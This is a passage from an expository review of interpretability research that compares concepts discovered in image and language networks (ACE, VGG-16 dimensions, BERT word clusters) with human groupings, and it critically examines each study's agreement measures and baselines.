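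Graziani and colleagues reported much higher agreement. Their participants said whether they agreed with labels that other participants had proposed, and agreement exceeded 91% on every question. Agreement was relatively low for dog breeds, where people disagreed about which animal they were looking at. The clusters came from a different method, so the gap between 56% and 91% doesn't measure the effect of the question alone. But the question surely matters, because people may accept a description they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Someone who would have written "wheel" may readily accept "tyre", "rubber" or "car part". A test that asks people to endorse labels also needs to include some plausible but wrong ones, to measure how often people accept those too.

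A computer can also propose the label. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) used CLIP, an image-and-caption model, to find the best match for each group of ImageNet images among 20,000 common English words. People then judged the quality of the names. A good result would show that the word suits the images, but it would give little evidence about whether people would have chosen that word or formed that group.

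Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, used a format between the two, in which online workers chose phrases from a fixed list. Their method, BotCL, learns concepts while it learns to classify. For photographs of birds, two workers gave exactly the same answer 53% of the time for the learned concepts, 60% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand, and 20% for random scribbles. For handwritten digits, the figures were 58%, 84% and 16%. Agreement on the learned concepts was therefore close to agreement on the hand-marked regions for birds, but far below it for digits.

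### Harder tests since 2025

Later studies have made such tests more demanding. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) compared the method it proposes with BotCL in a study with 72 participants. Participants could answer "none" if no image stood out, which counted as wrong, and could write "no pattern" if they couldn't name a group. In a new task, they saw four images of a concept and chose a fifth from several options. The wrong options came from other concepts in the same data set. The proposed method beat BotCL by up to 25 percentage points at finding intruders and up to 64 at completing the set. Intruder tests may therefore hide large differences between methods.

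*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed with a control experiment that guessing can be the wrong baseline. It used an established test in which people see images that strongly activate a unit of a network and images that activate it least, then decide which of two new images also activates it strongly. The control replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. They could rule out the image that resembled the weak examples. For ACE, a similar control would replace each cluster with random segments from its class and measure how often people still find the intruder.

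Colin and colleagues then had people describe, in their own words, features that sparse autoencoders found in six networks. They measured agreement as the average similarity between descriptions, computed with a language model. The average was 0.49 and 0.52 for two networks trained on ImageNet's class labels, and between 0.43 and 0.46 for four that had learned from captions or from images alone. This fits the idea that human labels make a network's groupings more like human ones, though the networks also differ in other ways. If the idea is right, results from an ImageNet classifier may overstate how closely other networks' groupings match human ones. People's confidence was a poor guide to their agreement, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, where their descriptions agreed least.

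ACE itself did much worse when Elisha, Barkan and colleagues retested it in *ConEx* (2026). Their 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and looked for the matching concept among five, all from the same class. They succeeded 58% of the time with ACE's concepts and found only half of the concepts recognisable. Participants could select up to three of the five, and *ConEx* doesn't explain how multiple selections were scored. If any selection that included the right answer counted as a success, choosing three at random would succeed 60% of the time, so the 58% is hard to interpret.

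The descriptions that participants wrote are more informative. Two people's descriptions of the same ACE concept were only slightly more alike than descriptions of different concepts from the same class, with average similarities of 0.41 and 0.34 on a scale based on word embeddings. Elisha and colleagues were testing a rival method, on five classes and a different classifier, so this isn't a direct replication of the 2019 study. Their own method scored better on every measure, with 72% correct matches and similarities of 0.52 for the same concept and 0.28 for different ones. But its concepts start as attributes listed by a language model, such as "floppy ears", which it then looks for in the images, so it's unsurprising that people describe them in similar words.

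Another kind of test measures whether the concepts help people predict the classifier's decisions. Fel and colleagues trained people on example images with explanations, tested them on new images, and divided their accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations. ACE scored 1.15 for telling huskies from wolves, 1.05 for leaves and 0.78 for two kinds of fox. CRAFT scored higher on all three (1.53, 1.15 and 0.87), but both methods scored below 1 on the foxes, meaning people were less accurate with the explanations than without them. *VisionLogic* (2025) used the same design, with ACE and CRAFT as comparisons. Such tests are a useful check on coherence because a group can make sense to people and still mislead them about how the network decides.

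### Seeing a group and making one

Even a hard intruder test does not show which feature people used to find the intruder. In an example question from De Santis and colleagues, the intruder is the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat. People can answer correctly using either species or colour, and the network may have used either distinction or neither. The paper's method also found groups of objects on white backgrounds and groups of animals and objects on dark ones. People can see what such images share when they are side by side, but someone sorting the photographs would be much less likely to put a truck with a rat because both had a white background.

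High coherence scores therefore support only the claim that people can find something the segments in a cluster have in common. To show that people would have grouped the segments the same way, researchers would have to ask participants to sort a class's segments without seeing the clusters. They would also have to include the thousands of segments that ACE discards, because human groupings are most likely to differ from the classifier's there. None of the studies above did this. The participants in Eschner and colleagues' study seldom came up with the same concepts for the same photographs, so a sorting study would probably produce several human groupings to compare with the classifier's.

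## Odd-one-out choices by people and by image networks

Researchers can give people and a network the same task on the same objects, instead of showing people finished groups. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Participants don't name anything or use a rating scale, and nobody tells them in what respect to compare the objects.

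The largest collection of such choices covers THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects with everyday English names. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version with 1.46 million choices by 5,301 online workers. The full collection has 4.7 million choices, but each pair of objects appears in only about eight triplets on average, so counting how often people kept a pair together gives only a rough estimate of its similarity.

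The odd one out is obvious in some triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not in others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure how predictable people's choices are, the researchers who collected the early data obtained 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets. They estimated that the highest accuracy any method could reach was 67.22%, compared with 33.33% for guessing. A method would reach this limit, called the noise ceiling, only by giving the most common answer to every triplet, so the ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which two people agree.

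### Getting choices from a network

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the 4.7 million choices to compare people with VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They represented each photograph by its 4,096 activations in the penultimate layer, just before the layer that scores the classes. For any three photographs, they calculated the dot product of each pair of activation lists, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The pair with the largest dot product counted as the most similar, and the remaining photograph was the odd one out. They did this for 20 million random triplets from 24,102 photographs, 13 of each object.

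Using dot products in this step affects which objects count as similar, because a dot product depends on how large the activations are as well as on how well their patterns match. Suppose a network had only two activations, with values (3, 0) for a knife, (3, 1) for a fork and (4, 4) for a candelabra. The dot products are 9 for knife and fork, 12 for knife and candelabra, and 16 for fork and candelabra, which makes the knife the odd one out. Cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, gives 0.95, 0.71 and 0.89, which makes the candelabra the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare many networks because it nearly always predicted people's choices at least as well as dot products did. The use of dot products may therefore explain some of the difference between VGG-16's choices and people's.

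### Fitting dimensions to choices

Mahner and colleagues then fitted the same model to both sets of choices. It describes each item i by a list of weights wᵢ, most of them zero and none negative. The similarity of two items is the dot product of their weights, Sᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ, and the probability that i and j stay together while k is the odd one out is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

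For example, the model might have three dimensions, for animals, metal and household things. The cat and the dog have weights (2, 0, 0), the knife and the candelabra (0, 1, 1), and the table (0, 0, 1). Among the cat, the dog and the candelabra, the model picks the candelabra with 96% probability. Among the knife, the table and the candelabra, it picks the table with only 58% probability.

The dimensions have no names at first. Fitting starts with 150 dimensions and random weights, then adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible while pulling most weights towards zero. It drops any dimension that matters for fewer than five items. Mahner and colleagues ran it with 32 random seeds and kept the run whose dimensions reappeared most reliably in the others. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Both sets of results share the assumptions of unsupervised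 concept discovery, since the same method was applied to people and to the network. The totals depend partly on the rule for dropping dimensions, so their similarity doesn't mean that the dimensions match.

The human dimensions accounted for 91.2% of the variation in similarity that could be explained given the noise in the data. On the early data, the model predicted about 64% of individual choices correctly, close to the ceiling of 67.22%, even though it gives each pair of objects a fixed similarity whatever the third object is. Including Tversky's proposal that other items change how similar two things seem would therefore improve these predictions little.

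### Cages among the animals

Two members of the laboratory labelled each dimension by looking at the images with the highest weights on it. They called a dimension semantic if the images shared a meaning, such as food or technology, and visual if they shared an appearance, such as being round or green. The other labels were "mixed" and "unclear". People's dimensions were mostly semantic, with a few mixed, whereas many more of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Only five of the human dimensions and six of the network's were unclear.

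Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the pairwise similarities from people with those from the network, gave a correlation of 0.55. Mahner and colleagues also matched each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly, and the best matches reached 0.80. On their own, these figures suggest that the network had learned several human concepts and rough versions of many others.

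To check the matches, they looked for images with a high weight on one dimension of a pair and a low weight on the other. In a pair that seemed to stand for animals, some animals had a high weight on the human dimension but a very low weight on the network's. The network's dimension was also high for some things that aren't animals, including natural objects, cages and mesh. This may be because photographs of animals often show vegetation or wire, so a dimension that responds to these things would be high for most animals. In a pair for string, the network's dimension also included objects that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

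Mahner and colleagues had already applied three standard checks to the network's dimensions, and all three supported the labels. Heat maps showed that sensible parts of a photograph drove each dimension. Images generated to score highly on a dimension fitted its label. Changing an object's colour or shape, or the background, mostly had the predicted effect. But heat maps and generated images mainly show what raises a dimension's score, so they are unlikely to reveal the animals that it misses. The comparison with a human dimension revealed them because it supplied a separate list of images that should score highly.

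### The same choice for different reasons

The network can also agree with people about a triplet without using the same dimensions. To find out what a choice depended on, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the predicted probabilities changed. For the knife, table and candelabra, removing the metal dimension makes all three pairs equally similar, and the probability of picking the table falls from 58% to 33%. Removing the household dimension, which all three objects share, lowers all three similarities by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The choice therefore depends on metal, whereas a network could pick the table because the other two objects are thin and shiny.

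Across 10 million random triplets, the most important dimension for people was most often semantic, even more often than the share of semantic dimensions among the 68 would suggest. Visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for the network. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on very different dimensions. High accuracy on the odd-one-out task is therefore weak evidence that a network groups objects by the distinctions people use.

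### What a single correlation hides

An RSA score of 0.55 means that the two tables share about 30% of their variance, but it doesn't show which distinctions they share. Broad categories can produce a high score on their own. For example, given ten animals and ten tools, people might rate the similarity of every animal–tool pair at 0.1, half of the 90 same-category pairs at 0.4, and the other half at 0.8. A network that gave every same-category pair a similarity of 1 and every animal–tool pair 0 would correlate with people at 0.88, even though it did not distinguish between any two animals or any two tools.

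In VGG-16 the agreement was spread over more dimensions than in this example. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to reach 95% of its match with the human table, so a handful of good dimensions can't explain the correlation. But many approximate dimensions can add up to the same score as a smaller number of exact ones. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2025) makes the same criticism of single alignment scores, and combines them with concept discovery to break down the agreement between networks by concept.

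A newer method finds the dimensions directly from a table of similarities. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, approximate the table S by a product WWᵀ with no negative entries in W. Each row of W describes an item and each column is a dimension. For a network, S can come straight from the activations, with no need to simulate millions of choices. For odd-one-out data, they estimate the similarity of two objects as

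sᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (mᵢⱼ + 2),

where mᵢⱼ is the number of triplets that contained both objects and cᵢⱼ the number in which people kept them together. A pair that people kept together in six of eight triplets scores 0.7. The method ignores pairs that nobody has seen, and it chooses the number of dimensions by how well they predict similarities left out of the fitting.

The same paper uses a simulation to measure how much RSA can miss. Four independent properties determined how similar the items were, and the researchers added noise to the similarity table. RSA compared one property at a time with the whole table, so the other three properties acted as further noise. Factorising the table first and then testing the matching dimension detected the true properties in much noisier data than RSA did. RSA was weakest for properties that contributed little to overall similarity. An RSA test could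 therefore miss some of the finer distinctions that a network shares with people, and a network can also score well without sharing them.

If the analyst allows too many dimensions in a factorisation, the extra ones may fit noise and still look meaningful, as the paper acknowledges. People would probably find such dimensions coherent in an intruder test, so the analyst must check whether a dimension predicts data left out of the fitting, as well as whether it makes sense.

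### Is the visual bias real?

The finding that networks rely more on appearance depends partly on the raters' labels. The raters did not know whether a dimension came from people or a network. Two of them agreed on 81.86% of the labels, and a third settled the rest. Corrected for chance, that agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.76 if the raters used the four labels equally often, and less if one label was much more common. Mahner and colleagues also repeated the comparison using a text embedding and again found a visual bias.

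Meaning and appearance are harder to separate when they coincide, as they often do. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for an earlier set of 66 dimensions derived from people's THINGS choices. Some clearly describe appearance, such as "red" and "tubular". Others combine meaning and appearance, such as "wood-related or brown", "paper-related or flat" and "tools or elongated". Wooden things are usually brown, so it may be impossible to tell from the images or people's choices which property matters. People and networks differ in their proportions of semantic and visual dimensions, and the exact proportions depend on how raters handle such cases.

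The images may also have favoured visual dimensions in the network. The human data use one photograph of each object, while the VGG-16 data use 13. If one photograph shows a red car and another a blue one, the network's choices can reflect the difference in colour, but the human data include only one of the cars. Mahner and colleagues used more images to estimate the network's dimensions more precisely. Fitting the network's choices on the 1,854 photographs used for the human data would show how much the extra images matter.

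Mahner and colleagues checked whether the bias was peculiar to VGG-16, and found that four other networks also had more visual and mixed dimensions than people. The bias was smaller in one of them, CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, but it was still present, so training on descriptions written by people does not by itself remove it. Another objection is that people may also recognise objects by their appearance, and use meaning only when they judge similarity. Mahner and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that the networks would still fail to capture how people judge similarity, which is what the task measures. They also call for more work on how the task's instructions affect the comparison. If people had to compare objects by appearance alone, their choices might well be closer to a network's.

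In a much larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) factorised the similarity tables of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Online participants then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions. Of the dimensions that reappeared most consistently, 80% were semantic or both semantic and visual, while 78% of those that reappeared least had no clear meaning. Purely visual dimensions were about equally common at all levels of consistency. So networks do share many semantic dimensions, and the dimensions that distinguish one network from another are mostly hard to interpret.

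The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions, used on its own, also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, getting 42% right compared with 37% for the other half. Both figures are far below the ceiling of 67%, though each comes from half a model. But the less shared dimensions contributed just as much to a model's overall similarity table, so an RSA of the whole table mixes dimensions that people recognise with ones that they don't.

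The same study used raw pixels and untrained networks as controls. Both scored near the bottom of the scale, which suggests that the shared dimensions don't simply reflect statistical regularities in the images themselves.

### What brings a network closer to people

In one of the first broad comparisons, Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that a network's accuracy on ImageNet had almost no correlation (0.099) with its agreement with people's odd-one-out choices. Size and architecture also made little difference to agreement. Agreement varied substantially among networks with the same architecture but different training objectives. It was clearly higher for networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet.

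They also looked for a linear transformation, a fixed way of reweighting and mixing a network's activations, that would improve its agreement with the THINGS choices. The transformation also improved agreement on images left out of the fitting and on two other sets of human similarity judgements. Much of the information behind people's choices must therefore already be in the activations, but weighted differently, much as the two codings of the whale, salmon, bat and robin differed only in their units. The dimensions for food and animals were easy to recover from the activations, but those for royal and sports-related objects were harder.

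Researchers have since trained networks on human similarity structure. *When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes one such method, AligNet, as a remedy for networks' difficulty with objects that are related in meaning but look different. The paper on the method, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), reports that the resulting networks agree better with people and perform better on a range of other tasks. In the study of 162 models, Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks that were further trained towards human similarity judgements. In eight of them, the dimensions became more like those of other networks. Because people's judgements were part of the training, these results show that a network can acquire a human notion of similarity, not that it already had one.

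Of the 162 models, 25 have the same architecture and training images but each learned a different visual task, which makes the effect of the task easier to see. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than networks trained on geometric tasks or simple image processing such as removing noise, as one would expect if groups follow the task. However, all 25 scored low compared with the other models, and the score measures how closely networks resemble one another, which only indirectly indicates how closely they resemble people.

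Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, varied the training task more systematically. They took CLIP's activations for the ImageNet photographs, found the directions along which the activations vary most, and split the photographs at the midpoint of each direction. Three such splits give eight classes, each containing a wide variety of images. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these classes. The eight-class network matched people's similarity judgements better than the same network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and better than all the large pretrained models they tested, including CLIP itself. The advantage over 1,000-way training also held for three more modern architectures. About 10,000 training images with the coarse classes were enough to beat 1,000-way training on more than a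 million.

A network can become more human-like by learning fewer distinctions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes require a network to separate breeds of dog as firmly as it separates dogs from furniture, whereas people who compare random objects mostly need the broader distinction. In Mehta and Bonner's plots, animals, food and vehicles form clearly separate groups in both people's judgements and the eight-class network, but more diffuse groups in the network trained on 1,000 classes.

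The measure also favours broad distinctions, as in the example of animals and tools. Mehta and Bonner's categories include 205 living things, so only about one random triplet in 750 contains three of them. The choices therefore provide little evidence about how people compare one animal with another. Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network did better in every category and for 82% of individual objects, but these scores compare each object with all the others. A network could improve its score for cats just by placing them further from hammers. To test whether the eight-class network also captures finer distinctions, researchers would need to calculate the correlation within each category.

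The source of the eight classes also matters. CLIP learned from captions, so its activations probably reflect many distinctions that people make in words. When Mehta and Bonner instead defined eight classes by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor), the network still matched people's judgements better than after 1,000-way training, though slightly less well than with the classes from CLIP. Classes based on raw pixels led to a poor match with activity in the visual cortex. The classes therefore have to follow suitable distinctions as well as being coarse. Human labels may not be essential, since classes derived from DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, gave broadly similar results.

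Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, extended the odd-one-out approach to language models. According to a summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they collected choices about the same 1,854 objects from the text-only ChatGPT-3.5 and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images. They fitted 66 dimensions to each model's choices and found interpretable ones, such as "animal-related", that aligned strongly with people's. The dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that specialise in faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that the choices of multimodal models were more consistent with people's. Both models are now old, and both learned from text in which people describe and classify these objects, so "naturally" in the title should not be taken to mean that the concepts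 emerged without human influence.

An image network can correlate positively with human similarity judgments without any training. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) compared eight trained networks and one with random weights against two sets of human similarity data. The random network's correlation was 0.11 on both sets, while seven of the eight trained networks scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Training clearly matters, but a network's score is only informative when compared with both an untrained network's score and the human ceiling.

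Vera also reanalysed experiments in which 520 adults learned invented words from example pictures and then chose what else each word could name. After three examples of a narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to 1.1% of the more distantly related items, such as other animals. After three varied examples, such as three different animals, they extended it to 77.5% of them, although the average distance between these items and the examples had changed only modestly. People draw narrow or broad groups depending on the examples they have just seen. A clustering algorithm that divides the items once can reproduce at most one of these groupings, even if its similarities match people's exactly.

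## Word clusters from BERT, labelled by annotators

Google trained BERT, a language model it released in 2018, to fill in words hidden from text. Because the same word can mean different things in different sentences, BERT computes separate activations for each occurrence of a word, depending on the sentence around it. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered these activations and asked people what the words in each cluster had in common. They were looking for groups that nobody had listed, whereas earlier studies had mostly tested whether language models contain categories that linguists already use.

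### From news sentences to clusters

Dalvi and colleagues started with 250,000 sentences of news from 2018, about five million words. They dropped words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and grammatical words such as "the" and "of". This left about 210,000 word occurrences, roughly 4% of the text. They ran the sentences through BERT and recorded the activations for each occurrence at every layer. BERT splits words missing from its vocabulary into pieces, so for those words they averaged the activations of the pieces.

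They then used Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. Each occurrence starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the within-cluster sum of squares, the quantity that k-means also reduces. If two clusters have a and b members and their centres are a distance d apart, merging them adds

ab/(a + b) · d².

Two clusters of 100 occurrences at a distance of 1 add 50 when they merge. A single occurrence at a distance of 4 from one of them adds only about 16, so the algorithm merges that occurrence first, even though it is four times as far away. A few odd words in a large cluster may therefore be an artefact of this rule.

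Dalvi and colleagues stopped merging at 1,000 clusters per layer. They chose this number by trial, to limit how many clusters had over 1,000 occurrences and how many had fewer than five different words. Two standard procedures for choosing the number gave unreliable results.

The frequency filter also shapes the clusters. The average cluster has 210 occurrences, and no word contributes more than ten, so it contains at least 21 different words. Without the filter, many clusters would probably consist of one common word repeated hundreds of times. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to models of computer code, and dropped the most frequent symbols because they dominated the clusters. Rare words in news are often names, so the filter may also explain why so many of the BERT clusters consist of names.

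### Agreeing that a cluster means something

Three annotators judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's final layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, together with the sentences the words came from, and said whether it was meaningful. The instructions counted a cluster as meaningful if its words were similar in meaning, grammar or form, so a set of two-digit numbers would qualify, as would a set of words beginning with "anti". Annotators who said yes also named the cluster. After the annotators resolved their disagreements, they counted 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) as meaningful. They used 174 different labels, 152 of which concerned meaning.

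Dalvi and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.61 for this question, which they call substantial agreement. But their appendix shows that the figure compares each annotator with the final answer, which that annotator had helped to decide. Each annotator matched the final answer on about 92% of clusters. If the final answer was always the majority's, at most one annotator dissented on any cluster, so two annotators agreed with each other on about 83% of clusters. Because each annotator called nearly nine clusters in ten meaningful, two of them would agree about 80% of the time by chance. Their kappa would then be only about 0.2, though it could be higher if the annotators settled disagreements another way.

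The agreement figures also cover only the yes-or-no questions, not the labels. Dalvi and colleagues give the example of a cluster of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence. One annotator could see Germany in it, another football, and a third first names or sentence position. All three would agree that the cluster is meaningful but would label it differently. In the study, a cluster could receive several labels, and annotators could reuse labels from a list that grew with each round. Reuse makes the labels more consistent, but two annotators who gave the same label had not necessarily thought of it independently. Naming also produced less agreement with Ghorbani and colleagues' image clusters, where people found nearly every intruder but agreed much less on names.

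The animal clusters show how much a label can add to a cluster. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT separates land, sea and flying animals. The words they list for "sea animal" include salmon, trout, crabs, eel, herring, octopus, oysters and squid. These are also seafood, and news stories may well mention them more often as food. Whales, dolphins or seals would help to decide whether the cluster represents sea animals or seafood, but the list includes none. The words listed for "land animal" include "Jaws", "Paw" and "Sumatran", which suggests that the cluster reflects the contexts in which animals appear as well as the animals themselves.

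Annotators also judged whether a cluster would still be meaningful if combined with its nearest neighbour in the hierarchy, such as American and British rock bands combined into rock bands. They said yes for 142 of 187 pairs (75.9%). Because annotators usually found both the finer and the coarser grouping meaningful, their approval of a cluster is little evidence that the network's own boundary is in the same place.

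To build BERT ConceptNet, a larger data set, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign new word occurrences to the annotated clusters. The classifier had a precision of 75% on held-out data, and they kept only assignments in which its confidence exceeded 0.97. This produced 997,195 labelled occurrences from two million further sentences. The precision measures how well the classifier reproduces the clusters, so its labels should not be counted as human judgements.

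### Why few clusters match existing categories

Dalvi and colleagues also automatically compared all 1,000 final-layer clusters with existing categories. They counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the category. 30% of clusters matched a part of speech, 23% a pattern of letter case such as an initial capital, and 10% a category from a standard set of semantic tags. Only 3.9% matched a category in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning.

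These low figures are compatible with the annotators' 87.1%. The annotators could invent a category for any relation they noticed, and their labels include *Game of Thrones* characters and removable storage devices. The automatic comparison could use only categories from its lists, and it required nearly all of a cluster's words to fit one category. For example, one cluster of food and plant words mixes singular and plural nouns, which the part-of-speech tags treat as different categories. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad classes, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech rose from 30% to 50%.

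A match can also overstate how much a cluster has in common with a human category. The follow-up paper, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), found that over 98% of the clusters that matched on letter case consisted of names. A cluster of footballers' surnames matches both "initial capital" and "proper noun", although the words may cluster together because of football. For the same reason, the 23% and the 30% probably overlap heavily and should not be added.

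Still, the automatic test is easier to compare with chance than the annotators' question. In a random set of 200 words, 90% would almost never be the same part of speech, so a match is clearly better than chance. Dalvi and colleagues didn't show annotators random sets, so nobody knows how many of them the annotators would have called meaningful.

### A direction with several meanings

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) did measure such a baseline in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to the activations, and random directions, which combine many neurons. For each neuron and direction, they took the highest-scoring sentences in a data set and had two annotators look for a pattern. As a baseline, the annotators also looked for patterns in random sets of sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons,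 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets.

The gap between 80% and 14% shows that sentences that score highly together tend to share something, so people were not just imagining patterns. But random directions did as well as neurons, so finding a pattern is not evidence that the network uses that direction. The same may be true of clusters. If most neighbourhoods of BERT's activations contain similar words, people will approve of many different ways of dividing the activations into clusters.

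The patterns also changed with the text. Neuron 221 seemed to stand for three different things on three data sets, and the average neuron had about 2.5 patterns across four data sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one data set. For example, the highest-scoring sentences might all be lists of goals in match reports and lists of ingredients in a cookbook. A reader who saw only one collection would give the direction too specific a name. The two annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns.

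Dalvi and colleagues used a single source of news, so the same difficulty applies to their clusters. Clustering occurrences of the same words in fiction or medical text would show which groups remain. Sajjad and colleagues found consistent results across different news samples and numbers of clusters, but they compared the rates at which clusters matched existing categories. Two clusterings can have the same rates and still group different words together.

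### Mothers and maids

One BERT cluster groups mothers, grandmothers and aunts with maids, nannies and housekeepers. Dalvi and colleagues describe it as a cluster of female roles. They note that the sentences often don't give anyone's sex, and conclude that BERT learned to associate these jobs with women from its training text. This is plausible. If so, the cluster reflects a pattern in the data, but many readers would reject being female as part of the definition of a housekeeper.

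However, all of these people also do domestic work or care for children, so the cluster may stand for the household rather than women. The two readings differ on whether fathers, butlers and actresses would belong in it. One example sentence praises the "good housekeeping" of welfare staff, where the word refers to an activity rather than a person. It may be in the cluster because its spelling resembles "housekeeper", especially if BERT splits both words into pieces. Researchers would have to test these alternatives before using the cluster as evidence of bias.

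Another example is the name Musa, which appears in a list of footballers who received yellow cards. The clustering of BERT's activations grouped this occurrence with names that the annotators associated with the Arab world, although the sentence was about football and other clusters contained football players. Each occurrence can belong to only one cluster, so the clustering can't show whether BERT also represents Musa as a footballer.

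It is hard to tell whether BERT groups words according to its task or according to text statistics. Its task was to predict words from their surroundings, so words that occur in similar surroundings also call for similar predictions. For example, BERT separates decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money. This distinction helps predict the next word, but simply counting which words follow the numbers would also reveal it. Clustering the same words by simple counts of their neighbours would show which groups need a trained network, but Dalvi and colleagues did not make this comparison.

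### Other layers, models and tasks

The annotators judged only the final layer because annotation is expensive. Sajjad and colleagues extended the automatic comparison to every layer of seven models, in a framework called ConceptX, without collecting new human judgements of the clusters. They also changed the filter, dropping words that occurred fewer than ten times and keeping up to ten occurrences of each of the others. Dalvi and colleagues, however, describe dropping words that occurred more than ten times. If both descriptions are accurate, the two studies clustered almost entirely different vocabularies.

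Averaged over layers, between 43.6% and 72.4% of a model's clusters matched an existing category, with BERT at 47.2%. XLM-R, a multilingual model, scored highest, but this doesn't necessarily mean it groups words more as people do. Multilingual models split words into many small pieces, and many of their clusters share only a sequence of letters. Such sequences accounted for up to 48% of clusters. They count as "human-defined" categories in this comparison, although many have no meaning to a reader.

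The kind of match also depended on the layer. Clusters in the early layers mostly followed spelling or the kinds of meaning that WordNet records. Clusters in the middle and later layers, where the activations reflect more of the sentence, more often matched parts of speech and other grammatical categories. WordNet lists a word's meanings without regard to context, which helps explain why so few final-layer clusters matched it.

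Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of the task. They started with CodeBERT, a model trained on computer code and text about it, and trained three copies further, each on a different task. In the original model, 33% of clusters shared a prefix. The share was 35% after training to label the grammatical role of each symbol, 37% after training to detect programs with errors, and 12% after training to identify the programming language. Of the 350 clusters, the number dominated by one grammatical role rose from 328 to 341 with the grammatical task and fell to 295 with the language task. The clusters therefore changed with the task, as they should if they follow what the task requires. However, the language task used programs in six languages, so some of its effect may come from more varied inputs.

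Sharma and colleagues also edited programs without changing their meaning. Renaming variables changed the clusters by about 0.33 on an index that runs from 0 for identical clusters to 1 for clusters with no members in common. Two clusters of 100 that share 80 members would score the same. Sharma and colleagues consider the clusters robust, but the result also means that variable names affect them even though the names don't affect what a program does. Comparing this with the change from rerunning k-means would show how much of the 0.33 comes from the names.

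### Language models as labellers

Naming thousands of clusters by hand is slow, so the annotation tool in *ConceptX* (2022) adds automatic labels from existing categories. Annotators still answer the same two questions as before. The suggested labels save time but may also steer annotators towards them.

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, had ChatGPT label the clusters instead, and three people checked the labels. They found 90.7% of them acceptable. They agreed more on whether a label was acceptable (kappa 0.71) than on whether it was accurate or merely imprecise (kappa 0.34).

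ChatGPT also named 21 of 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable. Those names may reflect relations that the annotators missed, or ChatGPT may produce a name for almost any list of words. Testing it on random lists would help distinguish these explanations. Its labels also described meaning more often than people's did (85.5% against 68.4%), so a survey of a network's concepts can look more semantic just because a language model labelled them. Mousi and colleagues then used this method to produce about 39,000 labelled concepts, far more than three people could check.

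Later studies relied on less human checking. Sharma and colleagues report that human annotators found 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels for code clusters acceptable, but their appendix says that a single expert who already knew the list of labels made these judgements, so agreement between annotators could not be measured. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a Mistral model to name clusters from their most frequent words, four example sentences and the model's most likely next words. It calls the names "hypotheses for inspection" and does not use them in the measures used to find the clusters. However, its summaries of how many concepts are semantic or syntactic depend on a language model's labels.

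*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, still uses Dalvi and colleagues' broad definition of a concept as any group of words with a shared linguistic relationship, such as words with the same prefix or the names of capital cities.

### Catalogues built from signs

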